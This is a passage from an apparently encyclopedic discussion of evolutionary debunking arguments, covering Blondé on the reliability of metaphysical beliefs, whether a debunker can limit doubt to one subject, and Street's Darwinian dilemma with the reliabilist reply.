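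Wilkins and Griffiths write that "debunking is not disproving." They think people might have had religious beliefs even if all of those beliefs were false, but that doesn't make the beliefs false. People also give arguments for God's existence, for example that the universe must have had a cause. Those arguments rely on general reasoning rather than an evolved tendency to see agents, so we have to judge them separately.

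### Where nobody can check

Evolved reasoning may be less reliable on metaphysical questions, such as whether the universe needed a cause, than in everyday life. Blondé (2023), in *EVAAN*, argues for this claim as a replacement for Plantinga's first premise. If naturalism and evolution are true, Blondé says, people should often be right about matters that others can check. Our ancestors chose leaders and mates partly for their intelligence, and could judge it by seeing whether a person's claims turned out to be true. For example, if Paul had told his companions that a tiger was the starting signal for a race, they might have found out that he was wrong.

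Nobody could check claims about whether anything exists beyond nature, so there was no evolutionary pressure to get them right. Naturalism, the view that nothing does, is one of these claims. Blondé concludes that people who accept both naturalism and evolution should not trust their belief in naturalism.

The story about leaders and mates is speculative, as Blondé more or less admits, but the point about metaphysics depends only on our having no way to test such beliefs. It resembles Darwin's doubt that human minds could settle questions about a First Cause. It gives a naturalist no reason to believe in the supernatural instead, since those beliefs are equally hard to check. Naturalists can respond by claiming less, for example that we have found no good reason to believe in anything beyond nature. They can also point to indirect evidence. People once explained lightning and disease by the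 acts of gods or spirits, and later found natural causes that they could test. Belief in naturalism therefore need not rest on untested intuition alone, though this evidence does not settle whether there is a God.

### Can a debunker doubt only one subject?

A debunking argument about morality takes its premises from biology, which does not depend on moral beliefs, so it can cast doubt on morality without casting doubt on biology. Bagwell's opponents cannot limit their doubt in this way, because they doubt our beliefs about objects, and the organisms that biology studies are objects. Mathematics is a harder case because biologists use it to work out how traits spread. Anyone who debunks arithmetic on evolutionary grounds has to show that they can state those grounds without arithmetic.

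The scope of the doubt also depends on what the debunker demands. If we must defend our moral beliefs without using any moral beliefs, then by the same standard it seems we should defend perception without using perception. Nobody can do that, so the demand would lead back to general scepticism. A debunker who wants to avoid this should argue only that we have a specific reason to think that selection did not favour moral beliefs for being true.

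Even that argument relies on judgments about what people have reason to believe. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy seminar, sets out a common response to Street, which is that if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Hunters who treated fresh tracks as a reason to believe that a deer was near ate well because there usually was one. To explain their success, we have to mention tracks and deer, but not a further fact that tracks *are* a reason for belief. Street says she thinks her dilemma does extend to reasons for belief. But then the judgment that realists ought to change their minds would also depend on our attitudes, and someone with different attitudes to evidence could ignore it without making a mistake.

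Reliabilists have a way to avoid this. On Goldman's theory, the hunters' belief is justified if beliefs formed in that way are mostly true. That reliability is a fact about hunters, tracks and deer, and it helps explain why the hunters ate. Street could ask how reliabilists know that justification is reliability rather than some other natural fact, as she asks realists who identify goodness with a natural fact. Reliabilists have one advantage in answering her, because the hunters wanted to know whether there was a deer nearby and so already had a reason to care whether their way of forming beliefs led to the truth.
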